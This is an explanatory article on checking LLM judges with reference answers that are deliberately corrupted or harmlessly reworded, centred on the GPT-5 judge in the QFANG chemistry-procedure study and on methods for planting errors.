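# Testing an LLM judge with corrupted and harmlessly reworded reference answers

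## What is an LLM judge, and why grade answers of known quality?

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that researchers prompt to grade another AI system's output. Developers use these grades to rank models and decide what to build next, so a judge that grades badly can mislead them. Researchers can check a judge by giving it answers whose quality they already know. For example, they can put an error into one copy of a correct answer and change only the wording of another. The judge should give the copy with the error a lower grade and the reworded copy the same grade as the original.

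Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe a judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more answers and produces a judgment, sometimes with a written explanation. The instruction contains the original task and specifies the form of judgment, which can be a score for a single answer, a preference between two, or a ranking of several. It may also contain written scoring rules (a rubric) and an answer that the researchers take as correct (a reference answer). In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

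In reference-guided judging, the judge sees a reference answer beside the answer it is grading. This suits factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable, and the gain on such tasks can be large. Chen and colleagues asked judges whether long chains of reasoning ended in the right answer. Adding a reference raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 60% to 89% and that of GPT-5.2 from 71% to 82%. A reference can also hurt. When GPT-5.2 compared the structure of scientific surveys, its agreement with experts fell from 42% to 31% once it had reference material.

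Researchers turn to LLM judges mainly because they now have to grade answers such as research reports and laboratory procedures. A program can't mark these as easily as a multiple-choice test, because two good answers may share few sentences. Human experts can mark them, but Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) raise the usual objection in *Judge Reliability Harness* that human grading is expensive and hard to scale. The answers are also getting longer. Those that Chen and colleagues collected average more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while most earlier collections for testing judges average a few hundred.

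### Why counting shared words does not work

Before LLM judges, the standard automatic method was to compare an answer with a reference and count the words they had in common. BLEU, which came out of machine translation, is the best-known metric of this type. Its usual version, BLEU-4, works with runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length it computes the fraction of the answer's runs that also occur in the reference, and it combines the four fractions like this:

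BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions, and B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the answer is shorter than the reference. In the related ROUGE family, ROUGE-1 compares single words in any order, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU does not measure meaning, and it gives no credit for a synonym, a paraphrase or a change of order. On long texts with a single reference, the score drops towards zero unless the wording is nearly the same. For this reason, *WILSON* (2026), a study of AI-written pathology reports, treats its own BLEU scores as a measure of "lexical mimicry" and not of correct diagnosis.

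*A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents QFANG, a model that writes the laboratory procedure for a given chemical reaction, and gives two examples of what word-overlap metrics get wrong. In the first, the reference procedure calls for sodium hydride (NaH) and the model writes sodium hydroxide (NaOH). Hydride is a far stronger base that chemists must keep away from water, and a reaction that depends on it will generally not run with hydroxide. Because the names look alike, a metric that compares strings takes off only a few points for what Liu and colleagues call a potentially dangerous misunderstanding. In the second, the reference uses "triethylamine" and the model writes "NEt₃", and the metric counts a mismatch even though both name the same compound.

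Liu and colleagues argue this from the examples and do not measure it, but the scores can be worked out by hand. If NEt₃ replaces the second word of the ten-word instruction "Add triethylamine to Mixture 1 and stir for two hours", nine of the ten single words still match, as do seven of nine pairs, six of eight triples and five of seven runs of four. The product of these fractions is 0.375, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is about 0.78. Replacing NaH with NaOH in the same position gives the same score, although that change is ruinous and the first is harmless. In a procedure of 150 words, changing one word in the middle leaves the score at about 0.98, whether the change is harmless or ruinous.

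The same weakness may appear on a larger scale in the scores that Liu and colleagues report. One of their comparison methods finds the most similar reaction in the training data and copies its procedure unaltered. It scored 60.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, given one retrieved example, scored 60.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that many test reactions closely resemble reactions in the training data, in which case some of the copied procedures may be decent answers. Another likely cause is that procedures share a lot of stock phrasing ("to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2"), and a copied text gets credit for all of it. Overlap scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. METEOR, another overlap metric that Liu and colleagues report, accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, but this helps only as far as its list of synonyms covers the subject.

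An LLM judge might do better, since its training data included both "NEt₃" and "triethylamine" and it can in principle work out what a wrong base would do. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge for this reason. Experiments are needed to show whether a given judge does better.

### Corrupted and benign controls

The common way to test a judge is to compare its grades with those of human raters. Dev and colleagues think this gives limited assurance. Agreement on a small sample is little evidence of how the judge will react to changes in, for example, an answer's formatting or length. The comparison also requires human grades, the expense the judge was meant to avoid.

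Answers of known quality avoid part of this problem. A researcher who changes one thing in a reference answer knows in advance which way the score should go. That knowledge serves as what software testers call a *test oracle*, an independent way of knowing the correct result.

A *corrupted control* is a reference answer with an error added on purpose, such as a wrong reagent or two steps in the wrong order, and it should score low. An error added this way is a *planted error*, unlike one that a model makes unprompted. A *benign control* is a reference answer changed only in ways that should not matter, such as "MeOH" for "methanol", and it should score high. Liu and colleagues call their corrupted controls "negative baselines" and their benign control the "Oracle baseline", which is unrelated to test oracles.

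"Negative" can mislead a reader who knows laboratory work. In a laboratory, a negative control is a sample that should give no signal, such as pure water in a blood test. If it does give a signal, something has contaminated the test. A corrupted procedure, by contrast, is still mostly correct, and a rubric that awards marks for separate parts may properly give it some of them. The corrupted procedures in the QFANG study received between 27 and 40 points out of 100. "Negative" there means "should score low", and how low is a matter of judgment.

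Corrupted controls measure *sensitivity*, which is how reliably the judge lowers the score for a substantive error. Benign controls measure *tolerance*, which is how reliably it leaves the score alone after a harmless change. Either is easy to achieve by itself. A judge that gave every answer 90 would have perfect tolerance but no sensitivity, and a program that failed any text not identical to the reference would catch every error but also fail every harmless rewording. A judge's results on corrupted controls therefore mean little without its results on benign ones. In the ten-word example above, BLEU lowers the score by the same amount for the planted error and the synonym.

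### Where the method came from

Researchers used this method on older metrics before anyone applied it to LLM judges. Much of the early work was on summaries of news articles, where researchers worried that a fluent summary might misstate the article.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) set out five conditions that a measure of factual accuracy should meet, including sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, they inserted one, two or three errors into each reference summary and computed the correlation between the number of errors and the average score. A sound metric should show a strong negative correlation. They ran the test on 500 examples from each of three datasets, two of news summaries and one of summarised conversations, and separated errors in names and other entities from other errors, such as a reversed adjective.

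When the planted errors were wrong names, ROUGE fell as it should. With the other errors, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L went up on both news sets. These are the average scores for one-sentence BBC summaries:

| Planted errors (not names) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.61 | 9.32 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 10.76 | 9.42 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 10.86 | 9.49 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 10.92 | 9.55 | 2.52 |

The scores are low because a single sentence is compared with the whole article. That may also be why they rise as errors are added, since a planted word counts as a match if it occurs anywhere in the article. The changes are small, and with only three levels of error any steady trend produces a correlation close to 1 or −1, so the direction is more informative than the coefficient. The direction is still wrong, because scores should fall as errors increase. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, a summary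 reports that Scotland's renewable energy output "increased by 45%", and replacing "increased" with "decreased" leaves the ROUGE-L score the same.

Gabriel and colleagues also checked the metrics on errors that summarising models had made themselves, and the results were less consistent. BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words, had fallen steadily with each planted error in all three collections. But on real model summaries of conversations, its correlation with the number of errors was 0.03, effectively zero. They concluded that planted errors are good for exposing weak metrics but that hand-checked model output is still necessary.

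The next year, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) made more use of harmless changes in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They wrote 34 templates for altering a text. Most did a specific kind of damage, but some only replaced a word with a synonym ("delicious" to "tasty") or contracted "we are" to "we're". They also asked people how much each change should lower a text's score, and found that the metrics disagreed with people's answers for several kinds of change.

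In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) built AdvFact to test six programs that decide whether an article supports a claim. They applied four kinds of edit to six sets of claims, making 24 diagnostic sets. One edit replaced a verb or adjective with its opposite, which always made the claim false. Another cut a clause or phrase, which they assumed left the claim true. Edits to numbers and names came in harmless and harmful versions. For example, "Isaiah Washington" could become "Isaiah" (harmless) or "Michelle Williams" (harmful). They left out synonyms because replacing a word with a listed synonym can introduce a factual error, a problem for anyone who builds benign controls.

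The results for a checker named FactCC show why the kind of error matters. It was right on 86% of one set of claims written by summarising models. Its accuracy was 87% after name edits but only 13% after reversals of meaning. Its training data had included swapped names but not opposites. Retraining it on half of the original data plus about 35,000 edited examples raised its accuracy on reversals to 80%, so it could learn to catch this error from examples. FactCC was also too strict about harmless changes. Its accuracy fell to 75% on claims that had only lost a clause, and when the researchers examined 140 of its mistakes, the most common cause was a true claim that left out some detail.

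These programs are now obsolete, and their figures are not evidence of how a current language model would perform, but the method is still in use. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on damaged answers and on "score-invariant" ones, which were changed in ways that should not affect the score. Dev and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, have since released software that generates both kinds of test for any judge, which it calls "discriminative" and "consistency" tests. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters numbers and shuffles sentences in several languages, and pads answers with repeated sentences to see whether a judge rewards length.

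Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, trace their work directly to GO FIGURE and AdvFact. Those earlier tests planted errors in summaries, which the metric or checker could compare with the source article. Gharsallah and colleagues instead plant errors in answers to open questions, which have no source article and can be checked only against the reference answer.

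## How did the QFANG chemistry study test its judge?

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research released the QFANG study in December 2025. They tested their judge, GPT-5, on three corrupted controls and one benign control. It gave the benign control an average of 90.5 points out of 100 and each corrupted control an average below 40. So GPT-5 could, on average, tell a badly damaged procedure from a harmlessly reworded one. The study contains much less information about how consistently it did this, or which parts of the rubric accounted for the lost points.

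### Where the reference procedures came from

A reaction equation shows what goes into a reaction and what comes out, but not which solvent to use, how long to heat the mixture or how to get the product out afterwards. QFANG fills in these details from the equation, writing them as a sequence of actions from a list of 25, such as "Add", "Wait" and "Wash". An action that produces a new mixture gives it a number ("to get Mixture 2") so that later actions can refer to it. The format is strict because Liu and colleagues want automated laboratories to be able to carry out the procedures eventually.

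The reference procedures come from a database of US patents. Patents describe experiments in ordinary prose, so the researchers had language models translate each description into the same format. GPT-4o then compared each translation with the original paragraph, and the researchers kept those it rated consistent with enough confidence. This left 905,990 reactions. The researchers set aside the most recent tenth, from patents published between July 2023 and June 2024, as a test set.

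The "correct" answer for each reaction is therefore a language model's transcription of a patent, and an error in either the patent or the transcription can make it wrong. Liu and colleagues note that patents often give inconsistent quantities or leave out purification steps. They filtered the worst of these procedures from the training data, but they describe no such filter for the test set.

### The judge and its rubric

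The judge was GPT-5 on its "high" setting, which makes the model reason for longer before it answers. The researchers gave it the reference procedure, the procedure to grade and a rubric, and it returned a score from 0 to 100 with a written justification. The rubric divides the points among four categories:

| Category | Points | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 40 | The core chemical change and the proportions of the ingredients |
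| Workup and purification | 30 | How the procedure separates the product from everything else |
| Conditions | 20 | Solvents and reagents |
| Safety and modern practice | 10 | Whether the procedure uses outdated or toxic substances |

GPT-5 also had to take off points when a procedure broke the required format. Liu and colleagues do not say how many.

The categories overlap, so one planted error can lower the score in several of them. A wrong reagent could lose points for the reaction and for conditions, and also for safety if the new reagent is toxic. Unlike in the other categories, a procedure that matches the reference exactly can still lose points for safety, because if the patent used a toxic solvent, a faithful copy will use it too.

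Liu and colleagues also used the same four headings (reaction, workup, conditions and safety) to filter the training data. A different model, Qwen3-235B, scored those procedures, and the study prints its instructions in full. They tell the model to lower the workup score for steps in a bad order, such as concentrating a mixture before stopping the reaction, and the safety score for an order that could cause a runaway reaction. GPT-5 may have had similar guidance, in which case two swapped steps could also lose points under more than one heading. GPT-5's instructions can't have been quite the same, though, because Qwen3-235B graded without a reference.

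### The four controls

Liu and colleagues made three corrupted controls. In the first, they replaced a key reagent with something that made no chemical sense. In the second, they reversed the order of two critical steps, and in the third they did both. For the benign control, they made only harmless changes, such as replacing a reagent's name with a synonym.

This table shows what these edits do to a text, using a procedure that QFANG wrote for making a carbamate, a kind of compound found in some drugs and pesticides. An alcohol reacts with an isocyanate, a highly reactive compound, in the solvent DCM, and a small amount of the catalyst DMAP speeds up the reaction. The patent's own version is a worse example because it uses far too much isocyanate. The top row gives QFANG's opening steps in shortened form, with names in place of chemical formulas. The other rows are illustrations, not controls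 from the study.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dissolve the alcohol and DMAP in DCM to get Mixture 1 | Add the isocyanate to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2 | Stir for 1 hour |
| Wrong reagent | As original | Add sodium chloride to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2 | As original |
| Swapped steps | As original | Stir for 1 hour | Add the isocyanate to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2 |
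| Both errors | As original | Stir for 1 hour | Add sodium chloride to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2 |
| Benign | Dissolve the alcohol and 4-dimethylaminopyridine in dichloromethane to get Mixture 1 | As original | As original |

Sodium chloride is table salt and can't turn an alcohol into a carbamate, so a procedure that uses it for this makes none of the product. The mistake is also easy to spot, whereas a careless reader might miss sodium hydroxide written in place of sodium hydride. GPT-5's score on nonsensical reagents is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a plausible wrong one.

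In the version with swapped steps, the isocyanate goes in after the hour of stirring. Washing comes next, and water breaks isocyanates down, so little of the isocyanate would have time to react with the alcohol. ROUGE-1 would still give this version a perfect score, because it ignores word order and every word of the original is still there.

The effect of a swap depends heavily on which two steps change places. Swapping steps 1 and 2 instead would make the text call for adding the isocyanate to Mixture 1 before Mixture 1 existed. A chemist could probably combine these ingredients in either order without much harm, so the chemical error would be small, but the procedure would no longer make sense as instructions for a machine. GPT-5 might take off points for the broken format alone. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they renumbered the mixtures after swapping steps. If they did not, the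 score on this control partly reflects how GPT-5 treats faulty numbering.

In the table, the benign version changes two names and the version with the wrong reagent changes only one, so a word-overlap metric would tend to penalise the benign version more. A judge that understands the chemistry should penalise the wrong reagent more.

### The scores

GPT-5 did do the opposite, by a wide margin. These are its mean scores for the controls, with the scores it gave to four of the models in the study:

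| What GPT-5 graded | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Benign control | 90.5 |
| QFANG-8B after reinforcement learning | 78.2 |
| QFANG-32B, fine-tuned only | 74.2 |
| QFANG-8B, fine-tuned only | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 with three examples | 67.8 |
| Swapped steps | 39.7 |
| Wrong reagent | 39.1 |
| Both errors | 26.8 |

"8B" and "32B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The fine-tuned models learned by imitating patent procedures and written reasoning about each reaction. One of them then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own procedures and a program rewards the better ones. The "3-shot" GPT-5 in the table had no special training, but its prompt included the three most similar reactions in the training data, with their procedures. It was the strongest of the outside models, and its judge was also GPT-5.

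Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge tolerates reasonable variation and penalises flawed procedures. The results support this well for average scores. The benign control scored about 50 points higher than each of the controls with one error, although all of these texts stay close to the wording of the reference. A judge that only measured resemblance to the reference could not have produced that gap.

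Some of their other descriptions are generous. They call 90.5 "near-perfect" and say QFANG's best score closely approaches it, but the gap is 12.3 points, which is larger than QFANG's 10.4-point lead over GPT-5. Their bar chart also has lines for the benign control and the control with both errors, but none for the controls with a single error. The chart therefore compares the models with a floor of about 27, although one serious error was enough to lower a procedure's score to about 39. All four of these models scored between 39.7 and 90.5, a range in which no control scored.

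### Why do two errors cost less than the sum of their costs?

The benign control has no planted error, so it is the natural baseline for measuring how much each error lowers the score. Compared with the control, the wrong reagent lowered the score by 51.4 points and the swapped steps lowered it by 50.8. Both errors together lowered it by 63.7 points, less than the 102.2-point sum of the separate drops, which would exceed the control's entire score. Adding swapped steps to a procedure that already had the wrong reagent lowered the score by another 12.3 points, about a quarter of the drop from swapped steps alone.

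Part of this is unavoidable, because a score can't go below zero. But the procedures with both errors still scored 26.8 points, so the judge could have taken off more.

There is a good chemical reason for it not to. In the carbamate example, a procedure that uses table salt makes no carbamate whether the salt goes in before or after the stirring. Swapping the order of these steps ruins a working procedure but does little further damage to one that already fails. A human marker might well take off most of the points for the wrong reagent and only a few more for the order.

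The rubric could produce the same pattern. If a procedure has already lost all 40 of its reaction points because of the wrong reagent, the swapped steps can't lower its score in that category any further. Alternatively, GPT-5 may give a low score once it finds a serious error and check the rest less carefully. The scores for each category would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report only totals.

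The judge must have taken points from more than one category, because no category is worth more than 40 points and each single error lowered the score by over 50. This is easy to explain for the wrong reagent, which could have lost all the points for both reaction and conditions. That would leave 40 points for workup and safety, close to the observed mean of 39.1. The match may be a coincidence, especially as even the benign control didn't get full marks.

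The points lost for swapped steps are harder to explain. The procedure still has the right solvents and reagents in the right amounts, so one might expect it to keep most of its 20 points for conditions. Even if it lost every point for the reaction, 10.8 of the 50.8 lost points would remain unexplained. Some swaps may have damaged both the reaction and the workup. The penalty for breaking the format may also have contributed, particularly if swapped steps referred to mixtures that did not exist yet. It is hard to say how much of the loss is due to bad chemistry without knowing which steps the researchers swapped.

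### Why did the benign control lose 9.5 points?

A procedure that differs from the reference only in harmless ways should get full or nearly full marks, but the benign control lost 9.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

GPT-5 may have treated some synonyms as mistakes, which would be a failure of tolerance. The format penalty could have had a similar effect if GPT-5 counted a new name as breaking the required syntax. Some of the edits may also not have been harmless. The researchers give only one example of their changes, replacing a reagent's name with a synonym.

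But the judge may have been right to take points off. Patent procedures often have gaps, and the rubric includes standards that don't depend on the reference. If a patent used a toxic solvent, the procedure would deserve the same deduction whether it said "dichloromethane" or "DCM". The safety category can't easily explain the whole loss, because it is worth only 10 points and almost every procedure would have to lose nearly all of them. But safety deductions and a few points off for incomplete workup could together explain much of the loss.

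Language models may also rarely give 100, even to a perfect answer. Liu and colleagues don't report a score for unchanged reference procedures, so the published average of 90.5 doesn't show how much GPT-5 penalized the synonyms. It would have applied no penalty if unchanged procedures also averaged about 90, but if they averaged 99, most of the missing 9.5 points would be a penalty for harmless rewording.

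The loss from harmless rewording is small compared with the 50 points deducted for an error, so it does not undermine the main finding. It is larger relative to the differences between models. QFANG's best version led GPT-5 by 10.4 points, and the two fine-tuned versions differ by only 1.9. An equal deduction for every model would not change these differences, but a deduction for unusual wording could favour models that write like the patents.

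### How the judge differs from QFANG's training reward

Liu and colleagues did not use GPT-5 to score procedures during reinforcement learning. They used a program that compares QFANG's procedure with the reference one action at a time, in order. The main part of the reward for each action is a sum:

R = R_format + R_type + R_necessary + R_optional

R_format is −1 if the action breaks the format, in which case it earns nothing else, and 0 otherwise. R_type is 1 if the action is of the same type as the one in the same position in the reference. If the types differ, the action gets 0 and the program does not compare the details. If they match, R_necessary and R_optional each add between 0 and 1, depending on how well the details agree. Necessary details define the action, while optional ones can vary without making much difference. A perfect action therefore earns 3 points. The program makes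 two further adjustments, one to discourage procedures longer than the reference and one to stop the model from overusing types of action that are easy to get right.

This reward counts equivalent actions as wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they accepted it to keep checking simple. For example, "Extract" and "Partition" are separate actions on their list, although chemists can use either word for shaking a mixture with two liquids that do not mix and then separating the layers. If the reference has "Extract" and QFANG writes "Partition", that action earns nothing. A harmless extra step can reduce the reward more. If QFANG begins by filling the flask with nitrogen and the reference does not, every later action moves down one place, and the program compares each with the wrong part of the reference.

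The program and the judge also weigh errors differently. In the carbamate example, the version with swapped steps would get no points for steps 2 and 3, because neither action has the right type for its position. The version with table salt would lose only some of the points for step 2, since adding salt is still an "Add" action. So the program would deduct far more points for the swap than for the wrong reagent. GPT-5 gave the two kinds of error almost the same score, which makes more sense if either one ruins the procedure.

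The cruder method had practical advantages. At the listed settings of 1,024 reactions per batch and 16 attempts at each, every batch contained more than 16,000 procedures to score. A program can score these quickly and gives the same answer each time, while GPT-5 on its high setting would have been slow and expensive.

The controls provide little evidence on whether the judge makes up for the program's strictness by giving credit for equivalent actions. The only benign change that Liu and colleagues describe is a change of name, and accepting "MeOH" for "methanol" is much easier than recognising that two differently organised procedures would work equally well. The benign control may also have included some reorganised procedures.

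Reinforcement learning that rewarded closer agreement with the reference raised the smaller QFANG model's score from the judge, GPT-5, from 72.3 to 78.2. Its BLEU-4 score also rose, from 59.4 to 61.3. The judge's score may have risen simply because the chemistry improved, since copying a good procedure more exactly usually helps. GPT-5 may also give some credit for resemblance itself, in addition to deducting points for obvious errors.

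### What the paper leaves out

The most basic omission is the number of procedures in each control. Liu and colleagues also do not say how many they used to grade the models. The test set has about 90,000 reactions, but they may have used far fewer. In a separate comparison of procedure formats, they had another OpenAI model, o3, grade about 80,000 entries and said that limited access to the model kept them from grading more.

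The number of procedures matters for small differences. The uncertainty in a mean, called its standard error, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For illustration, if the standard deviation were 20 points, 100 procedures would give a standard error of 2 points, and the 0.6-point difference between swapped steps and wrong reagents could easily be due to chance. With 90,000 procedures, the standard error would be less than 0.1 points, and the difference would probably be real. The 50-point gap between the benign control and the single errors would be convincing in either case.

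Liu and colleagues also leave out the spread of the scores, which is a more serious gap because a mean can't show how reliably the judge lowers the score for an error. The average of 39.1 for wrong reagents could come from a judge that gave nearly every procedure about 39, or from one that missed one error in five. GPT-5 would produce the same average if it gave the procedures with missed errors 90.5, as though nothing were wrong, and the rest about 26. The difference would matter a great deal to someone using this judge to catch dangerous procedures. Similarly, the mean of 90.5 for harmless edits could hide a minority that GPT-5 marked down heavily.

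The judge's full prompt is also missing, even though Liu and colleagues print the prompts for translating the patents, checking the translations, filtering the training data and running the comparison that used o3. For GPT-5 they give only the four categories, the points for each and a penalty for format errors. Without the prompt, other researchers can't repeat the test exactly or see whether it told GPT-5 to accept synonyms or to watch for steps in the wrong order. Such instructions could improve the judge's results on the controls without making it better at finding errors that the prompt doesn't mention.

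There is also no rule for choosing what to change. Liu and colleagues replaced a "key" reagent and swapped "critical" steps. A chemist, a program or a language model could have decided which ones qualified, and each might choose quite differently. The choice affects how hard the test is, since swapping the reaction with the final purification is much easier to notice than swapping two washes.

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5 as an "expert-level" judge but do not compare its grades with those of chemists. The controls show that GPT-5 moves scores in the right direction, but not whether 39 is the right score for a procedure with two steps reversed. One chemist might give it 10 because it wouldn't produce anything, and another might give it 60 because a colleague could spot the mistake and correct it. This matters more for grading the models than for the controls, because the models' procedures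 presumably contain both large and small faults that GPT-5 has to weigh against each other.

A later version of the paper could fill these gaps, but there was no sign of one in April 2026. Microsoft's record of the work by Liu and colleagues still listed it as unpublished and linked only to the December preprint. This is limited evidence, because nobody had edited the record since the day it went online.

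## How are corrupted and harmless versions made and checked?

Researchers can make controls like those in the QFANG study with a program that applies fixed rules, a language model instructed to insert an error, or a human editor. Every method will produce some faulty controls. A judge may then look careless for rightly giving full marks to a "corrupted" answer that is still correct, or too strict for rightly marking down a "harmless" rewording that has lost a fact.

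### Fixed rules

Rules work best on text with a regular structure. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested judges on records of AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri started from runs that two automatic checkers had accepted and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error drawn from eight kinds. Some errors made a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too large or too small, while others named the wrong patient in the order or left out a blood test that should have come first. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless copies by reordering the fields in a request or adding a zero to the end of a reported number.

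Copies like these take almost no effort to make once someone has written the rules, and the researcher knows exactly where each error is. The checkers can also be used to test the harmless copies, and all 60 still passed both. This is firmer evidence that nothing important changed than a reader's impression, although it covers only the properties the checkers test.

The main weakness of rules is that they cover few kinds of change. A judge that catches every tenfold overdose might miss a 30% overdose, and one that tolerates reordered fields may still mark down a different but equally good plan. Rules also apply regardless of context. A zero at the end of a laboratory result is harmless, but hospitals discourage it in drug doses because a hurried reader can misread "1.0 mg" as "10 mg". In chemistry, a rule that replaces one base with another might swap triethylamine for diisopropylethylamine,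 which does the same job in many reactions, so the "error" would often change nothing. Ghafouri's own rules rate each error's potential harm, and the lowest rating means no plausible effect on the patient, though no clinician reviewed the ratings.

### Errors written by a language model

A language model can alter ordinary prose and choose an error that suits the context, but its edit may not introduce an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in 74 papers. A program then removed edits that left the text unchanged or broke its formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed those that looked like typos or left the statement true, such as a new parameter value that was still within the stated limits. The researchers read 40 of the surviving edits and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors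 and 5 to be ambiguous.

The best AI reviewer in the study caught 71.6% of the planted errors. If the 40 edits are typical, a perfect reviewer that flagged only real errors would score between about 83% and 95%, depending on how the ambiguous edits are counted. Some of the best reviewer's misses may therefore be due to faults in the test.

A subtler problem is that models may plant the kinds of errors that models spot easily. The same study warns of this, since its reviewers were language models too. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how such a bias could look. Annotators took 164 of 196 faulty model-written programs for students' work, and they rated the model's mistakes as more plausible than the real ones. But 68% of the model's mistakes were of two textbook kinds, wrong conditions and wrong boundaries. The students' mistakes were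 more varied, and 28% fitted none of the study's named categories. A judge that does well on the model's errors could therefore still struggle with the students'.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 plant exactly one, two or three clinically significant errors in each reference report, with no more than one per sentence. In one set of reports the errors were false findings, such as a liver lesion that the original did not mention, and in the other they were omissions. They told GPT-4.1 not to make changes that keep the meaning, such as replacing "normal" with "unremarkable". GPT-4.1 then checked whether each change was plausible for the body part and type of scan, and could retry a failed change up to five times. An expert who read 100 of the results still found 6 implausible.

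The plausibility check did not cover whether a report contained the right number of errors or whether they were serious. Even one of the prompt's own examples makes an unintended second change. It is meant only to add sludge to a normal gallbladder, but the original report also rules out widening of the bile ducts "intrahepatic or extrahepatic" (inside or outside the liver), and the altered version rules it out only inside. A model that follows this example may drop a second fact without anyone counting it.

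To see how well judges counted the errors, Bologna and colleagues computed Kendall's correlation between the number planted and the number the judge reported. It is 1 when reports with more planted errors always get higher counts, and 0 when the two are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with three prompts:

| Judge's prompt | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN (lists and counts errors) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
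| VERT (also gives an overall score) | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| VERT with ten graded examples | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The figures are based on 2,064 planted false findings and 2,130 planted omissions. A judge that reported exactly one extra error in every report would still score a perfect 1, so the figures are not detection rates. The judges' error counts follow the same pattern as the figures. All the judges Bologna and colleagues tried found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one.

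Omissions may be harder to notice because a false finding appears in the text, while a judge can spot a missing one only by going through the reference line by line. The way GPT-4.1 made the omissions may also have contributed. In one example from the prompt, a report of gallstones becomes "The gallbladder is unremarkable." This contradicts the reference as well as omitting the gallstones, so a judge could reasonably classify it as a different type of error.

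Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that the same model, GPT-4.1, made and checked the errors. They saw no sign that it was better than other judges at finding them, which is mildly reassuring that the errors don't favour GPT-4.1. The errors could still be easy for language models in general to find.

### Errors written by people

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to plant errors in summaries of news articles. This produced 889 pairs, each containing a reference summary and a copy that a worker had changed as little as possible to introduce one error. The researchers told workers which of seven types of error to make for 693 of the pairs and let them choose for the other 196.

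Workers earned $0.50 per edit, or about $15 an hour, so an edit took around two minutes. All 889 edits would have cost about $445, not counting fees, qualification tests and the time the researchers spent checking every edit by hand. The edits were cheap because any careful reader can write a subtly wrong account of a news story. Writing a subtly wrong chemical synthesis or radiology report requires a chemist or a radiologist, whose time costs far more.

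When Ma and colleagues asked workers to add a specific type of error to summaries, 16% of the edits were of another type. One worker, asked to get a time or place wrong, instead raised the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million. The researchers relabelled these edits and kept them, since they were still errors. Without that check, the results for each error type would have been unreliable.

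Gharsallah and colleagues, who had a language model plant errors of increasing severity, write that BUMP used human editors because model-made errors differ systematically from human ones. Ma and colleagues present that difference as a finding, not as their motive. The metrics they tested scored 50–70% at separating good summaries from bad ones on BUMP, and mostly 70–84% on an older collection of summaries written by models. Guessing would score 50%. The evidence for a difference is weaker than these scores suggest, because the errors in the older collection were accidents that happened while models wrote whole summaries, so we can infer little from them about the errors a model would make if told to plant one. BUMP's errors were also deliberately tiny, which would make them hard to catch whoever wrote them.

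Ma and colleagues also found that a summarising model assigned lower probability to the human-edited summaries than to its own. It would probably do the same with correct human summaries, because it generates text by searching for wording to which it assigns high probability.

How easily an error is caught seems to depend on the writer's instructions as well as on who the writer is. In one of the BUMP articles, thieves reach a vault through a "communal" elevator shaft. A worker told to introduce an error about a person or thing changed the shaft to a staircase, and nine of twelve metrics scored the altered summary lower than the original. A worker free to choose any error changed "communal" to "private", which is wrong only because the article mentions that several businesses use the elevator, and only four metrics scored that summary lower. Ma and colleagues chose this example to illustrate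 the difference, but the metrics also generally did worse on the free edits across the whole collection. A prompt that lists error types for a language model may likewise make its errors easier to catch.

### Harmless changes that do harm

A benign control needs the kind of edit that the radiology prompt forbade. Replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" is safe enough, but larger rewordings often lose content. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tested whether questions still asked for the same thing after being automatically rewritten in the style of people who speak English as a second language. Human raters found that the core content survived in only 60–73% of cases, depending on the rewriting method. With random typing errors, it survived in 88% of cases at the lowest error rate and 63% at the highest. Deliberately imperfect English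 is an extreme case, and a careful paraphrase should do better. But a researcher who assumed that all of these rewrites were harmless would have blamed the model for many failures that the rewriting caused.

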